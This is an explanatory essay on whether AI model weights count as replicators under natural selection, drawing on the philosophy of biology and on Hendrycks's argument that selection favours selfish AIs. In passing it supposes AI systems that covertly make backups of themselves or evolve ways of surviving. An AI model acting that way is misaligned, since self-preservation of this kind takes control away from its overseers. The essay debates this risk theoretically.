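# Evolution without replicators and the claim that AI selection acts on model weights

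## What does it mean to call model weights replicators?

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ, when offspring tend to share their parents' differences, and when some variants leave more offspring than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain organisms, but it doesn't require cells or DNA. Several writers on AI risk now apply it to AI systems. Companies build many models, copy and adapt the ones that do well, and drop the rest. If that amounts to natural selection, it could favor traits nobody set out to build, including some that are bad for people.

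Anyone who argues this way needs to explain what is evolving. One answer is the model's weights, the numbers a trained model computes with, because weights are what people copy. On this weight-centered view, weights or patterns within them are the replicators in AI evolution, playing roughly the part of genes, so selection acts on them.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems open to Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The things they say might evolve include much more than weights: a system's components, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected. According to their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), he agrees that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

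### How developers make, copy and use a model

Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Such a model has an architecture, which is a fixed recipe for calculation, and weights, a very long list of numbers that the recipe uses. The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Anthropic describes the result of this stage, called pre-training, as a predictive model that can simulate a wide range of characters from its training data. Further training turns it into an assistant.

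The training program periodically saves the model's weights to disk in a weight file. Each saved state is called a checkpoint, and it can be copied or trained further. To run the model, a computer loads the file into memory and performs the calculation. Each running copy is called an instance. A popular model may run as thousands of instances at once, all using the same weights, and conversations don't ordinarily change them.

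A deployment is a model put into service in one setting, with its instructions, tools and safeguards. A bank's customer-service assistant and a programmer's coding agent can be deployments of the same checkpoint, and they may behave quite differently.

Developers can make a new model from an old one in several ways. In fine-tuning, they train an existing checkpoint further, for example on legal documents, and save the result as a new checkpoint, leaving the original unchanged. In distillation, they train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student learns to answer as the teacher does without receiving any of its weights. They can also start from random weights and keep only the architecture, the data and the know-how.

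*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the adjustments within one training run as the development of a single model, comparable to an embryo's growth. In its account, evolutionary selection begins when people choose which finished models to copy, modify, deploy, distill or abandon.

### Replicators and interactors

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), where he argued that genes, not organisms, are the units of selection. He later defined a replicator in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). This definition is so broad that it includes a photocopied page.

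Dawkins also gave replicators three properties that matter for evolution. The first is longevity, which belongs to the type rather than the physical object. A gene can persist through its copies for millions of years, although no single molecule of DNA survives for long. The second is fecundity, or making many copies. The third is copying fidelity, the accuracy of the copies, without which any advantage would be lost within a few generations.

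How large a replicator can be depends on whether the organism reproduces sexually. In sexual species, chromosomes exchange segments before they pass to the offspring, and the longer a stretch of DNA is, the more likely this exchange is to break it up. An entire sexual genome never survives intact, which is why Dawkins settled on something as small as the gene. Where there is no sex, he wrote, one can treat "the entire genome of an asexual organism as a replicator". He added that the organism itself still does not qualify. A change to an organism's body, unlike a change to its genome, does not usually pass to its offspring.

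In Dawkins's scheme the organism is a "vehicle", a machine that carries replicators and helps them spread. The philosopher David Hull thought this too closely tied to genes and bodies, and in 1980 he proposed two roles of more equal standing. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) gives his definitions. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications, and an interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes replication differential. Dark moths in sooty industrial towns are the textbook case. The moths were the interactors because birds ate or missed whole moths, and the genes for wing color were the replicators because they passed intact to the next generation. Hull argued that the question "what is the unit of selection?" has no single answer unless the person asking specifies which role they mean.

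The weight-centered view has the same ambiguity. Users interact with instances of a model in particular deployments, not with the weight file on a disk, and how well those instances perform affects whether developers keep, copy or retire the file. On Hull's terms, the natural reading is that weights are replicators and deployments are interactors. But even if weights are replicators, it does not follow that "they are what selection acts on". That claim is true if "acts on" means "changes the frequency of", but false if it means "directly encounters and sorts", because selection encounters and sorts deployments.

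### Three conditions without a replicator

There is an older way to state what natural selection needs. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave it in 1970 as three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in those traits.
- Differing fitness: individuals with different traits leave different numbers of offspring.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes Lewontin's version of the conditions and describes it as generally accepted, while noting some minor disagreement, mostly about the role of random drift. The conditions don't mention replicators. They require heredity only in the sense of a correlation between parents and offspring, and as Godfrey-Smith points out, it did not matter to Lewontin what causes that correlation. For example, tall parents tend to have tall children, which is enough heredity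 for selection on height even though height itself is not copied.

To show that AI systems evolve, someone can look for a copied thing with the properties Dawkins listed, or check whether a population of models meets Lewontin's conditions. Showing that a population meets Lewontin's conditions does not show that anything in it has the properties Dawkins listed. Writers on AI often treat the two tasks as the same.

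### The whole file, or patterns within it

The weight-centered view comes in two versions, and they disagree about the size of the replicator.

In the whole-file version, the complete set of weights is like a genome. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses this version in one of its experimental setups, where a program loads a model's weights, mutates them and saves the result as offspring. The model's text output is its phenotype, the counterpart of an organism's body and behavior. An accident in producing the text can affect how well the model does, but the offspring inherit only changes to the weights. This closely fits Dawkins's remark about asexual genomes, including his reason for excluding the organism as a replicator.

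Turtel defends the other version in the essay *Darwin's LLMs*. Turtel quotes Dawkins's definition of a replicator, says that AI models "are–or embed–replicators", and then chooses the second option, identifying the replicator as the "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied, rather than the whole model. As evidence of selection, Turtel points to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and where downloads of language models range from none to millions. Developers choose models by size, capabilities, speed and benchmark performance, so whatever produces those qualities spreads.

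The idea is attractive because it would let a single tendency, such as covertly making backups, spread across many otherwise different models. But traits and patterns of weights are different things. A trait shows up in behavior and depends on the instructions and tools as well as the weights, while a pattern of weights is part of a file. Turtel mentions a case in which a trait spread without any copying of weights. Anthropic researchers found that a model with a liking for owls could pass the preference to another model through training data made up only of numbers. The shared preference does not show whether the second model's weights also came to hold the same pattern as the first's.

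Dawkins's reasoning also supports Turtel less than it seems to. Dawkins treated the gene as the unit of selection because sexual reproduction breaks up anything larger. Developers who copy a checkpoint copy all of it, so a pattern that makes the model useful and a pattern that does nothing end up in the same number of copies. Fine-tuning can separate them by overwriting one and leaving the other intact, and so can merging, in which developers combine the weights of two models. Where neither happens, patterns within a lineage don't compete, so by Dawkins's reasoning the unit of selection is the whole file.

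The pattern version could still be right about models that developers fine-tune repeatedly. George Williams, the biologist whose work Dawkins extended, proposed in 1966 that hereditary information counts as a gene in the evolutionary sense if selection for or against it is several times stronger than the rate at which it changes by itself. A pattern of weights would meet this test if it survived repeated fine-tuning for long enough that choices among models could make it common. Researchers could measure this, at least for patterns they know how to find. Turtel says that modified models keep most of their parent's traits "unless fine‑tuning overwrites them", but gives no figure for how often it does.

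### What Hendrycks is committed to

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the most prominent argument that AI systems will evolve. He mostly does not hold the weight-centered view, though it is easy to read him that way.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from Lewontin's conditions, which he calls variation, retention and differential fitness. "Retention" is his word for heredity, and it requires only that developers make each generation of AIs by copying earlier ones, learning from them or being influenced by them in any way. Copying weights would meet this condition, but so would imitation, or training a model from scratch with the datasets and architectures that worked last time. He says explicitly that retention does not require reproduction, so his argument would hold even if no files were copied. For support he cites the Price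 equation, a formula that splits the change in a population's average trait into a selection part and a transmission part. He notes that the equation requires similarity from one iteration to the next, not copying. His lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), also list copying, modification and imitation as routes to retention.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), is closer to Dawkins. It repeats that retention needs only some similarity between generations, but then extends Dawkins's "gene's eye view" into an "information's eye view", in which pieces of information are what spread or fail to spread. But in the printed text, selection also acts at the higher level of organisms. The stronger wording, that information is "the level of selection relevant to AI systems", appears in the review answers on the book's website, AI Safety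 Book.

Hendrycks treats weight files as one of several carriers of "information". The others include code that developers copy into new models, designs that they imitate after hearing of a rival's success, and training data that existing AIs help to create. He is committed to heredity of some kind and, in the textbook, to units of information that spread at different rates, but neither commitment is specific to weights.

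Which of these he means matters for the second of the two steps in his argument. The first step is that natural selection will apply to AIs, which requires only Lewontin's conditions. The second is that selection will make AIs selfish, meaning that they will further their own propagation at others' expense, even without malice. Boudry and Friederich contest this second step in *The Selfish Machine*, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) questions it again. The website defends the step by arguing that individual organisms can be altruistic toward relatives, but information has no similar mechanism, so selection at the level of information tends to produce selfishness.

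This conclusion seems hasty, even given Hendrycks's own examples. His textbook describes bacteria that live in chains of clones, where roughly one cell in ten dies to supply the others with nitrogen. The dying cell's information spreads through its copies, so "selfish" information produces a self-sacrificing individual. Instances that run on the same weight file are clones in much the same sense. If the file is the replicator, selection might favor much cooperation among its instances, though this gives them no reason to avoid harming humans. If the unit of selection is the instance or the deployment, the prediction could be different.

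### The best case for weights

The claim that the whole weight file is a replicator can also be defended without relying on Hendrycks, and the case is strong on Dawkins's three properties: longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. An instance may last for minutes, but its checkpoint can stay on a disk for years, and copies of it can outlast the disk. One file can be downloaded millions of times. Computers copy files exactly and can verify the copies, which makes the process more accurate than DNA replication.

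A weight file can count as a replicator even though it cannot copy itself. Godfrey-Smith counts one thing as a replicate of another if the two are similar in the relevant respects and the earlier one helped produce the later one in a way that explains the similarity. A photocopy is therefore a replicate of the original page, even though the machine does the copying, and a copy of a weight file is a replicate for the same reason. Turtel makes a similar point about viruses, which cannot reproduce without a host's cells but evolve faster than most cellular life.

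Weights also carry most of a model's abilities. A model given different instructions and tools can still write French or fix a program, but if its weights were replaced with random numbers, the instructions and tools would be useless. Some abilities do depend on the rest of the deployment, since a model without a search tool cannot look up this morning's news. Still, someone who could copy only one object to get the model back would choose the weight file.

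Exact copying gives less support to the view that weights are replicators than it seems to, though, because selection needs variation and a perfect copy adds none. In DNA, a single process copies the sequence and occasionally introduces errors. AI models are copied and changed in separate operations. A file transfer preserves every number in the weights, while fine-tuning is meant to alter them. The near-perfect fidelity therefore applies only to file transfer, where no evolution can occur. Fidelity is much less certain in fine-tuning, where evolution is possible.

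Three deeper objections come from the philosophy of biology, where they arose in the debate over genes and organisms. No published work appears to apply James Griesemer's concept of the reproducer, or the charge that gene-level accounts are mere bookkeeping, to model weights, so applying them here is an inference. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection needs only heritable variation in fitness, so AI systems could evolve whether or not weights, or anything else, are replicators. Griesemer holds that the basic unit is a reproducer, something that develops and makes new things of its kind that can do the same, with parts of the parent passing into the offspring. A copied file doesn't seem to develop or to pass on any of its matter. The bookkeeping objection is that a count of which weights have become common may record the results of selection, while the causes lie in how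 deployments fared with the people who used and paid for them.

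## Can natural selection work without replicators?

Dawkins and Hull both tended to write as though natural selection always needs a replicator. Godfrey-Smith disagrees. He made his case in a 2000 paper, refined it in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) and extended it in the book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009).

The argument depends on Lewontin's second condition, that offspring resemble their parents. Selection can change a population as long as parents and offspring are more alike than pairs of individuals picked at random, however unlike they are in absolute terms. A replicator has to meet an absolute standard, because its structure must be passed on largely intact. Suppose parents and offspring differ in height by two centimeters on average. They resemble each other strongly if random pairs differ by twenty centimeters, but not at all, in the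 relevant sense, if random pairs also differ by two. Godfrey-Smith concludes that any degree of similarity short of 100 percent is enough in some populations and too little in others, so no fixed standard of copying can serve as a general condition.

Sexual reproduction gives Godfrey-Smith another reason to think that selection doesn't require replicators, because a child resembles both parents without being a copy of either. Dawkins would answer that the genes themselves are still passed on as copies, which is true on Earth. Godfrey-Smith sees this as a fact about how heredity happens to work here, and thinks selection doesn't depend on it.

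To show how heredity could work without copying, he imagines an organism that uses its DNA to make proteins and then breaks the DNA down. At the end of its life, it uses the proteins as a template to build new DNA for its offspring, which no real organism does. A change to either the DNA or the proteins would reach the next generation. One could still call the DNA a replicator that is copied indirectly, but then the proteins would qualify equally, and the same variant would be counted twice. With more stages like this, and more outside causes that can alter what passes through them, the likeness between parent and offspring is eventually transmitted by the whole network of causes rather than by any single structure.

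Birdsong is a real but mild case. A song a young bird learns exists first as sound, then as structures in the bird's brain, then as sound again. Godfrey-Smith thinks much of human culture is far messier. He puts all this cautiously, and the extreme case is imaginary, but a coherent possibility is enough to refute a claim about what selection requires.

In 2000 Godfrey-Smith still wanted to keep replicators, but to explain less with them. He thought they explain why differences pass from parents to offspring, while the whole life cycle explains how each generation rebuilds something as complicated as a body. He wanted biologists to stop describing genes as programming organisms or copying themselves, and suggested that "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator". He also allowed that replicators matter enormously in practice. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry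 (now a co-author of *Evolvable AI*) had argued that, given how chemistry works, only nucleic acids such as DNA can reliably pass on a huge and open-ended range of variants. Godfrey-Smith conceded that inheritance without replicators may only ever have a limited role in worlds like ours.

The 2009 book goes further by dropping the requirement that individuals fall into types. Pierrick Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes its claim that "the grouping of entities into types is in no way essential to Darwinian explanation". A population could evolve even if every individual were unique and individuals were only more or less similar to each other. The book treats replication as a special case of reproduction, which comes in several kinds, and grades populations by how fully Darwinian they are.

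### An example with numbers

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two parents reproduce asexually in the same environment, and the larger parent leaves more offspring.

| Parent's size | Offspring's sizes | Mean size of offspring | Mean change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Two of the larger parent's offspring match it in size, and the other five offspring match neither parent, so size does not pass reliably from one generation to the next.

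Size is still heritable. Heritability measures how closely differences among offspring follow differences among parents. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when the average size of each parent's offspring is plotted against the parent's size. Here the parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring differ by 0.05 on average, so the slope is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2, whereas exact copying would give a slope of 1.

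The parents' mean size is 0.875, and the mean for the seven offspring is about 0.879. This tiny rise depends entirely on selection. If both parents had left equal numbers of offspring with the same family averages, the mean would have stayed at 0.875.

The Price equation shows why the rise is so small. One common form is:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait, in this case size, and ΔZ̄ is the change in its mean. Relative fitness, w, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The selection part, Cov(w, Z), is the covariance of relative fitness and size, which is positive when larger individuals tend to leave more offspring. In the transmission part, ΔZ is the difference in size between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E_w(ΔZ) is the average of those differences, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring.

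The selection part counts each parent's own size once for every offspring it leaves, which gives a mean of (3 × 0.75 + 4 × 1) ÷ 7, or about 0.893. This is 0.018 above the original mean. The transmission part weights the gaps in the same way, which gives (3 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.10) ÷ 7, or about −0.014. The two parts add up to the observed rise of about 0.004, with imperfect inheritance cancelling four fifths of the gain from selection.

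If each parent had produced exact copies, every gap would be zero, the transmission part would vanish, and the mean would have risen by the full 0.018. Exact replication is therefore a special case of the equation, as the 2009 book says. Copying errors that cancel out within each family have the same effect. In an example from the encyclopedia, the smaller parent has offspring of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the larger has offspring of 0.75, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.25. Only one of the seven matches its parent, but each family's average does, so heritability is 1 and the mean rises as much as it would with perfect copying.

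The share of the change attributed to selection depends partly on how one writes the equation. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version whose selection term is the covariance between a parent's fitness and the average trait of its offspring, and whose transmission term weights all parents equally. Under this version, the entire rise of 0.004 in the first example is due to selection and none to transmission. Godfrey-Smith replies that each version mixes fitness and inheritance somewhere, and he treats neither as superior. The mean rises without replicators under either version, but 0.018 is not the single correct amount of selection in this population.

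### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

Godfrey-Smith admits that variation, heritability and differences in fitness do not guarantee change. One of his examples is a population of three short and three tall individuals. The short individuals and two of the tall ones leave one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The third tall individual leaves seven, but three of them are short. Tall individuals have more offspring on average, and their offspring are taller on average, yet the population's mean height does not change because the tall individual with the most offspring passes on its height less reliably than the others. In the Price equation, the transmission term exactly cancels the selection term.

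A steady bias in inheritance can also cancel the effect of selection. The philosopher Robert Brandon uses wealth as an example. Richer people might have more children, but if children tend to end up poorer than their parents, average wealth need not change. In Godfrey-Smith's numerical version, the average stays the same even though heritability is 0.74.

He responds by separating two projects. One is to write a recipe that predicts change, which requires simplifying assumptions such as unbiased inheritance and generations that do not overlap. The other is to define evolution by natural selection without trying to predict change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* defines it as change due to inherited variation that causes differences in reproduction rates. The word "causes" excludes accidents and free riders. If a useless trait spreads only because it happens to accompany a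 useful one, only the useful trait evolved by natural selection.

Godfrey-Smith's definition doesn't require variation to be random, so selection can work on changes that somebody made on purpose, although it may then explain less of the result. The definition also doesn't distinguish natural from artificial selection, a contrast he considers theoretically unimportant in biology. So developers can deliberately fine-tune models and choose among them without ruling out natural selection in his sense.

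### Bourrat's defense of perfect inheritance

Bourrat thinks that whether selection requires perfect inheritance depends on the question being asked. Imperfect inheritance is enough if the question is whether selection plays some part in a population's evolution, alongside other processes, which he calls the contextual perspective. Inheritance has to be perfect if the question is what selection does by itself, which he calls the pure perspective. An offspring that differs from its parent brings new variation into the population, and Bourrat classes this as mutation because differences in reproductive success did not create it. A population with imperfect inheritance is therefore always undergoing at least two processes.

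Bourrat says he drew the line between selection, mutation and chance on independent grounds, in reply to the concern that his conclusion is true only by definition. He asked what makes some individuals leave more offspring than others, and he counts the difference as selection only if its cause is a stable feature of the individuals themselves, rather than luck or location. He imagines individuals whose heights differ only because they live at different points along a gradient of food. Offspring settle near their parents, so tall parents have tall offspring and heritability, measured as a slope, is positive. But there is no selection on height, because the height differences come entirely from where the individuals live.

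The warning is fair because the slope cannot distinguish inheritance from shared surroundings. Checkpoints from one company could likewise resemble each other just because the same people trained them on the same data.

On the main question, though, Godfrey-Smith can accept nearly everything Bourrat says. Real populations always undergo several processes at once, and biologists who say that a population evolves by natural selection do not mean that selection is the only one. Bourrat also uses "perfect" to mean exact copying most of the time, so even his pure case allows a little mutation. He ends by treating the two perspectives as complementary. His argument supports studying perfect replication as an ideal case, but it is not a reason to deny that selection occurs without it.

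### Replicators and complexity

In *Underqualified*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2011) defend the replicator concept against a reviewer, Matt Gers, who had used Godfrey-Smith's book to criticize their work. They are social scientists who apply Darwinian ideas to habits, firms and institutions. They grant that evolution does not require replicators, which must themselves have evolved from something simpler. But they argue that Godfrey-Smith attacks a crude version of the concept, in which replicators are things that copy themselves. They define replicators as mechanisms that store information inside an interactor. Under this definition, replicators can vary continuously, and sexual reproduction counts as replication.

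In its broad form, replication requires only causation, similarity and a transfer of information, and Hodgson and Knudsen say that this concept converges with what Godfrey-Smith calls reproduction. This reconciles the two positions more than it defends the claim that natural selection needs replicators.

Hodgson and Knudsen also define a narrower concept, the generative replicator, which is a replicator that also contains something like a program for turning signals from the environment into instructions for developing its host. Genes qualify, but photocopies and birds' nests do not. They argue that evolution cannot produce structures of potentially unbounded complexity without generative replicators, and that the potential for complexity grows only if copying errors are kept to a minimum.

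This claim is about what selection can produce, whereas Godfrey-Smith's is about whether selection can happen at all, so both could be right. The worked example suggests why fidelity would matter. With a heritability of 0.2, the population kept only a fifth of the gain from selection, and an intricate adaptation that depends on hundreds of successive improvements would be hard to build up at that rate. Anyone who fears that AI systems will evolve elaborate ways of surviving therefore needs to show that models vary, resemble their predecessors and differ in success, and also that improvements last long enough to build on each other.

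### How alike do copies have to be?

The grain problem is that whether one thing counts as a copy of another depends on how finely we describe them. No offspring is identical to its parent if we describe them in enough detail, but almost any offspring is if we describe them loosely enough. Some defenders of memes, Dawkins's proposed units of cultural transmission, accept coarse descriptions, including Maarten Boudry, the critic of *Evolvable AI*. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that without a principled way to choose the grain, it is arbitrary to say that replication is fundamental to selection.

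Coarse descriptions can't always save the view that selection needs replicators. In the first example above, both parents have offspring of size 0.8. To count every offspring as a copy of its parent, we have to put sizes 0.75, 0.8 and 1 in one category. But then the two parents are also the same type, so there is no variation for selection to act on.

Bourrat accepts that his own view faces the problem. He holds that it makes no sense to say that selection occurs in a population without specifying a grain of description. The problem is somewhat less serious for heritability, since a slope measures resemblance by degree rather than as a yes or no, but somebody still has to choose which trait to measure.

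Whether one set of model weights counts as a copy of another depends on how they are compared. Fine-tuning that moves every weight by only a millionth produces a checkpoint that is not a numerical copy of its parent, though the two may behave indistinguishably. But comparing behavior might also count a distilled student as a copy of its teacher, although it received none of the teacher's weights.

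### Selection by survival alone

Some philosophers go beyond Godfrey-Smith and hold that selection doesn't require reproduction either. A standard example comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz, with some mica. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay, while the quartz grains survive, wash downstream and end up on beaches. The remaining grains are more resistant to weathering on average than the original grains, although none had offspring. A company that deleted its worst checkpoints and trained no new ones would raise the average quality of its collection in the same way.

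Godfrey-Smith is reluctant to call culling without reproduction natural selection. According to *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat 2013), he wrote in 2007 that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient alone, and his book calls it artificial to extend the concept to things that do not reproduce. Okasha calls such culling weak selection and considers it uninteresting because it cannot produce adaptations. Bourrat answers that it could in principle, with enormous luck or an enormous population, but concedes that this is nearly impossible in practice. He also admits that whether to call it evolution is mostly a matter of terminology.

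His more important claim is that selection can produce replicators. He supports it with computer simulations that start with about 5,000 individuals, each with its own fixed chance of surviving each step. If none of them can reproduce, the population dies out. Adding one individual whose offspring can't reproduce only delays extinction.

The outcome changes once offspring can inherit the ability to reproduce. Even if parents pass it to at most 20 percent of their offspring, the population recovers from an initial decline and then holds its size. In this version offspring do not inherit their parents' chances of survival, and the hardiest individuals level off at about 5 percent of the population. When Bourrat lets offspring inherit those chances exactly, the hardiest individuals take over the population.

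In another simulation, Bourrat starts again with unreliable reproducers and adds small random mutations that raise or lower how often and how faithfully parents pass on the ability to reproduce. After roughly 100,000 steps, more than 99.5 percent of the population can reproduce, and they pass on the ability almost perfectly. He argues that fidelity in other traits can evolve in the same way, which would make replicators an outcome of selection rather than a precondition for it.

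These simulations show that fidelity can evolve if mutations can adjust it in small steps, as Bourrat assumes. They do not explain how things that merely survive begin to reproduce, because he adds the first reproducer by hand.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argued in 2012 that when chemical reactions compete for limited materials and energy, the more stable and efficient ones tend to prevail, and molecules resembling replicators can emerge as a result. Mathieu Charbonneau argued in 2014 that selection does not need lineages of parents and offspring. Both summaries come from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which supports the view that replicators can be products of selection. Wilkins and Bourrat wrote the 2018 version of the entry, so it is not a neutral source. Still, even Dawkins described the survival of the fittest as a special case of a more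 general "survival of the stable".

Bourrat thinks that even if natural selection can work through survival alone, it still requires heritability. An individual that persists unchanged resembles its earlier self, and he counts that resemblance toward heritability.

### What this means for weights

If natural selection doesn't require replicators, as Godfrey-Smith argues, then proponents of the weight-centered view can't infer that weights are replicators just because AI systems evolve by natural selection and weights are the best candidates. Critics also can't show that AI systems don't evolve just by showing that fine-tuning alters weights too much for them to count as replicators.

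Even if selection doesn't require replicators, model weights can still be replicators. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection could work without them, but in the same paper he calls genes replicators, and copied weight files also meet his definition. Whether a new checkpoint is a replicate of an old one depends on how developers made it.

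## What is a reproducer, and must parent and offspring share matter?

James Griesemer, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that evolution doesn't need replicators, but for a different reason. Godfrey-Smith thinks the replicator concept demands more similarity between parent and offspring than selection requires. Griesemer thinks reproduction shouldn't be defined by similarity at all. He thinks one organism is the offspring of another because it grew from a piece of the other's body, and how much they resemble each other is a separate question.

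### What the replicator concept leaves out

Dawkins developed the concept of the replicator by generalizing from the gene. He wanted it to cover ideas and tunes as well, so he left out features specific to genes, such as being molecules inside cells, and kept the pattern that survives from copy to copy. Griesemer calls the result the informational gene. In *The Informational Gene and the Substantial Body* (2005), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that once a theory leaves out matter and mechanism, it no longer implies that genes are inside organisms, or even parts of them. It implies only that replicators and vehicles are correlated, through "causal connections of a completely unspecified sort". He warns that such a theory may be "bankrupt" as an account of causes in biology, the field Dawkins started from.

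John Wilkins, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, made a similar point in a blog post, *Thermodynamics, and the origin of replicators* (2010). He argued that abstractions don't cause anything, so replicators must be physical objects if they do anything. For example, only actual bowling balls knock over pins, not the set of all bowling balls. Wilkins also thought Griesemer was a little unfair to Dawkins, who clearly treats replication as a causal process.

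That reservation seems right. Biologists can use a general theory and fill in the causes case by case, as they do with Lewontin's three conditions. Griesemer's criticism applies when someone draws a causal conclusion from the general definition alone, for example that anything we can call a replicator must control whatever carries it.

Griesemer (2000), in *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, also doubts that DNA is a good model of copying. When a cell duplicates its DNA, the two strands of the double helix separate and each becomes the template for a new partner, so each new molecule contains half of the old one. A photocopy contains no material from the original. Dawkins based his concept of the replicator on the passing of a pattern and left out the passing of material, which Griesemer thinks creates a line of descent.

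### Progeneration and development

Griesemer defines a reproducer in terms of two processes, progeneration and development. Progeneration, his own term, means making new individuals of the same kind with material overlap, so that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. When a bacterium divides, all the initial parts of the two new cells come from the old one. When animals mate, the offspring starts as a merged egg and sperm, each of which was part of a parent. Griesemer compares a photocopy of a painting with half of the torn canvas. Only the torn half contains material from the painting, although the photocopy may look much more like it.

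Material overlap isn't enough for reproduction, though. The parts that pass to the offspring must also include working mechanisms that enable it to develop, like those in a fertilized egg. If you cut a loaf of bread in half, both halves consist of parts of the old loaf, but they have no such mechanisms, so the loaf hasn't reproduced.

Griesemer defines development, at a minimum, as acquiring the capacity to reproduce, which most organisms lack when their lives begin. He deliberately requires no other particular likeness between the generations. For example, wingless parents can have winged offspring, and asexual parents can have sexual ones.

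Godfrey-Smith agrees with him on this point, and in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) he uses ferns as an example. A leafy fern releases spores, and each spore can grow into a small, flat plant that looks nothing like its parent. These small plants produce sex cells, which fuse and grow into leafy ferns. If offspring had to look like their parents, neither plant would count as reproducing.

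A reproducer is something that makes new things partly from its own parts, and those new things can develop until they can do the same. Griesemer argues that this definition is recursive, though it looks circular because it explains reproduction by development and development by reproduction. An animal develops through the reproduction of its cells, and a cell has to grow and duplicate its internal parts before it can divide, so each level of reproduction depends on reproduction at a smaller scale.

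The series has to end somewhere, and Griesemer proposes that it ends with things that can reproduce as soon as they exist, a condition he calls null development. His best candidate is an autocatalytic cycle, a loop of chemical reactions in which any member can regenerate the whole loop without first changing its own structure. He leaves open how closely real chemistry fits this description. If nothing fits it, the definition has no bottom level.

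### The tree of modes of multiplication

Griesemer arranges these ideas as a tree, and he and the philosopher William Wimsatt published a simplified version in 2007. The table follows it from top to bottom.

| Mode | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Multiplication | An increase in the number of individuals |
| Copying (a side branch) | Multiplication that transfers properties but no parts |
| Progeneration | Multiplication that transfers parts |
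| Reproduction | Progeneration in which the parts include mechanisms of development |
| Inheritance | Reproduction in which those mechanisms have evolved |
| Replication | Inheritance in which the evolved mechanisms use a code |

Copying splits off at the first fork of the tree. A photocopied page fits Dawkins's definition of a replicator, but it cannot count as replication on this tree because no part of the original passes into it. From progeneration downward, each mode is a special case of the one above. Replication comes last, as a refined form of reproduction that some organisms evolved.

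Griesemer therefore uses "replication" much more narrowly than Dawkins does. He doesn't think genes replicate by themselves in this narrower sense, because a gene is only one part of the machinery that gives offspring the capacity to develop. Like Bourrat, he thinks accurate heredity must have evolved from something less accurate.

He argues that parents hand over parts because doing so makes them depend less on what surrounds the offspring. If a parent passed on only a blueprint, the receiver would already need the means to act on it, but an egg can carry that machinery with it. Yolk, for instance, frees an embryo from needing outside food for a while, although more yolk may also slow cell division.

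Photocopying is at the other extreme. The machine has to hold a sheet's entire pattern and rebuild it on another sheet, so it is far more complicated than the paper it copies. It also needs repair staff and a supply of parts. This is a good explanation of why material overlap is so common in living things, but it doesn't show that overlap is necessary, because photocopiers work as long as somebody maintains them.

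Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith were the first to publish the reproducer concept, in a 1997 paper that drew on a manuscript Griesemer had circulated. They were studying the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to many-celled organisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought each transition involved a new or more inclusive way of making offspring.

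Griesemer suggests that after such a transition, the new, larger units could at first pass on their traits poorly, which would make selection among them inefficient. Selection could still favor units that develop more reliably, and as development improved, so would inheritance at the new level. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, however, still held that replicators had to come before the other transitions.

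### Why not count the whole life cycle?

Griesemer worked out much of this in response to developmental systems theory, whose supporters also think that biologists overstate the importance of genes. The psychologist Susan Oyama laid its foundations in the 1980s, and Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed it in the 1990s. They point out that genes are only one of many things an organism needs to develop. A turtle also needs a nest in the sand, and a plant needs sunlight. Griffiths and Gray saw no more reason to say that the instructions for development are in the genes than in the environment. They concluded that the replicator is the entire life cycle, including every resource that reliably helps to rebuild it.

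Griesemer agrees that genes aren't master controllers, but objects that Griffiths and Gray kept the idea of replication after discarding what had made it precise. Dawkins could at least explain how a gene replicates. In a life cycle, "replication" has to cover the sun continuing to shine, birds reusing an old nest and cells dividing. If it means only that features of one cycle recur in the next, the theory has established only a correlation between parents and offspring that nobody doubted.

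Griesemer sorts the resources by how they become available in each generation. Some persist, like the sun, which contributes to every generation of plants without reproducing. Some go away and come back. Organisms construct others from materials around them, as a turtle makes a nest from sand. Others develop out of reproducing material, as an animal's cells do, and only these involve reproduction.

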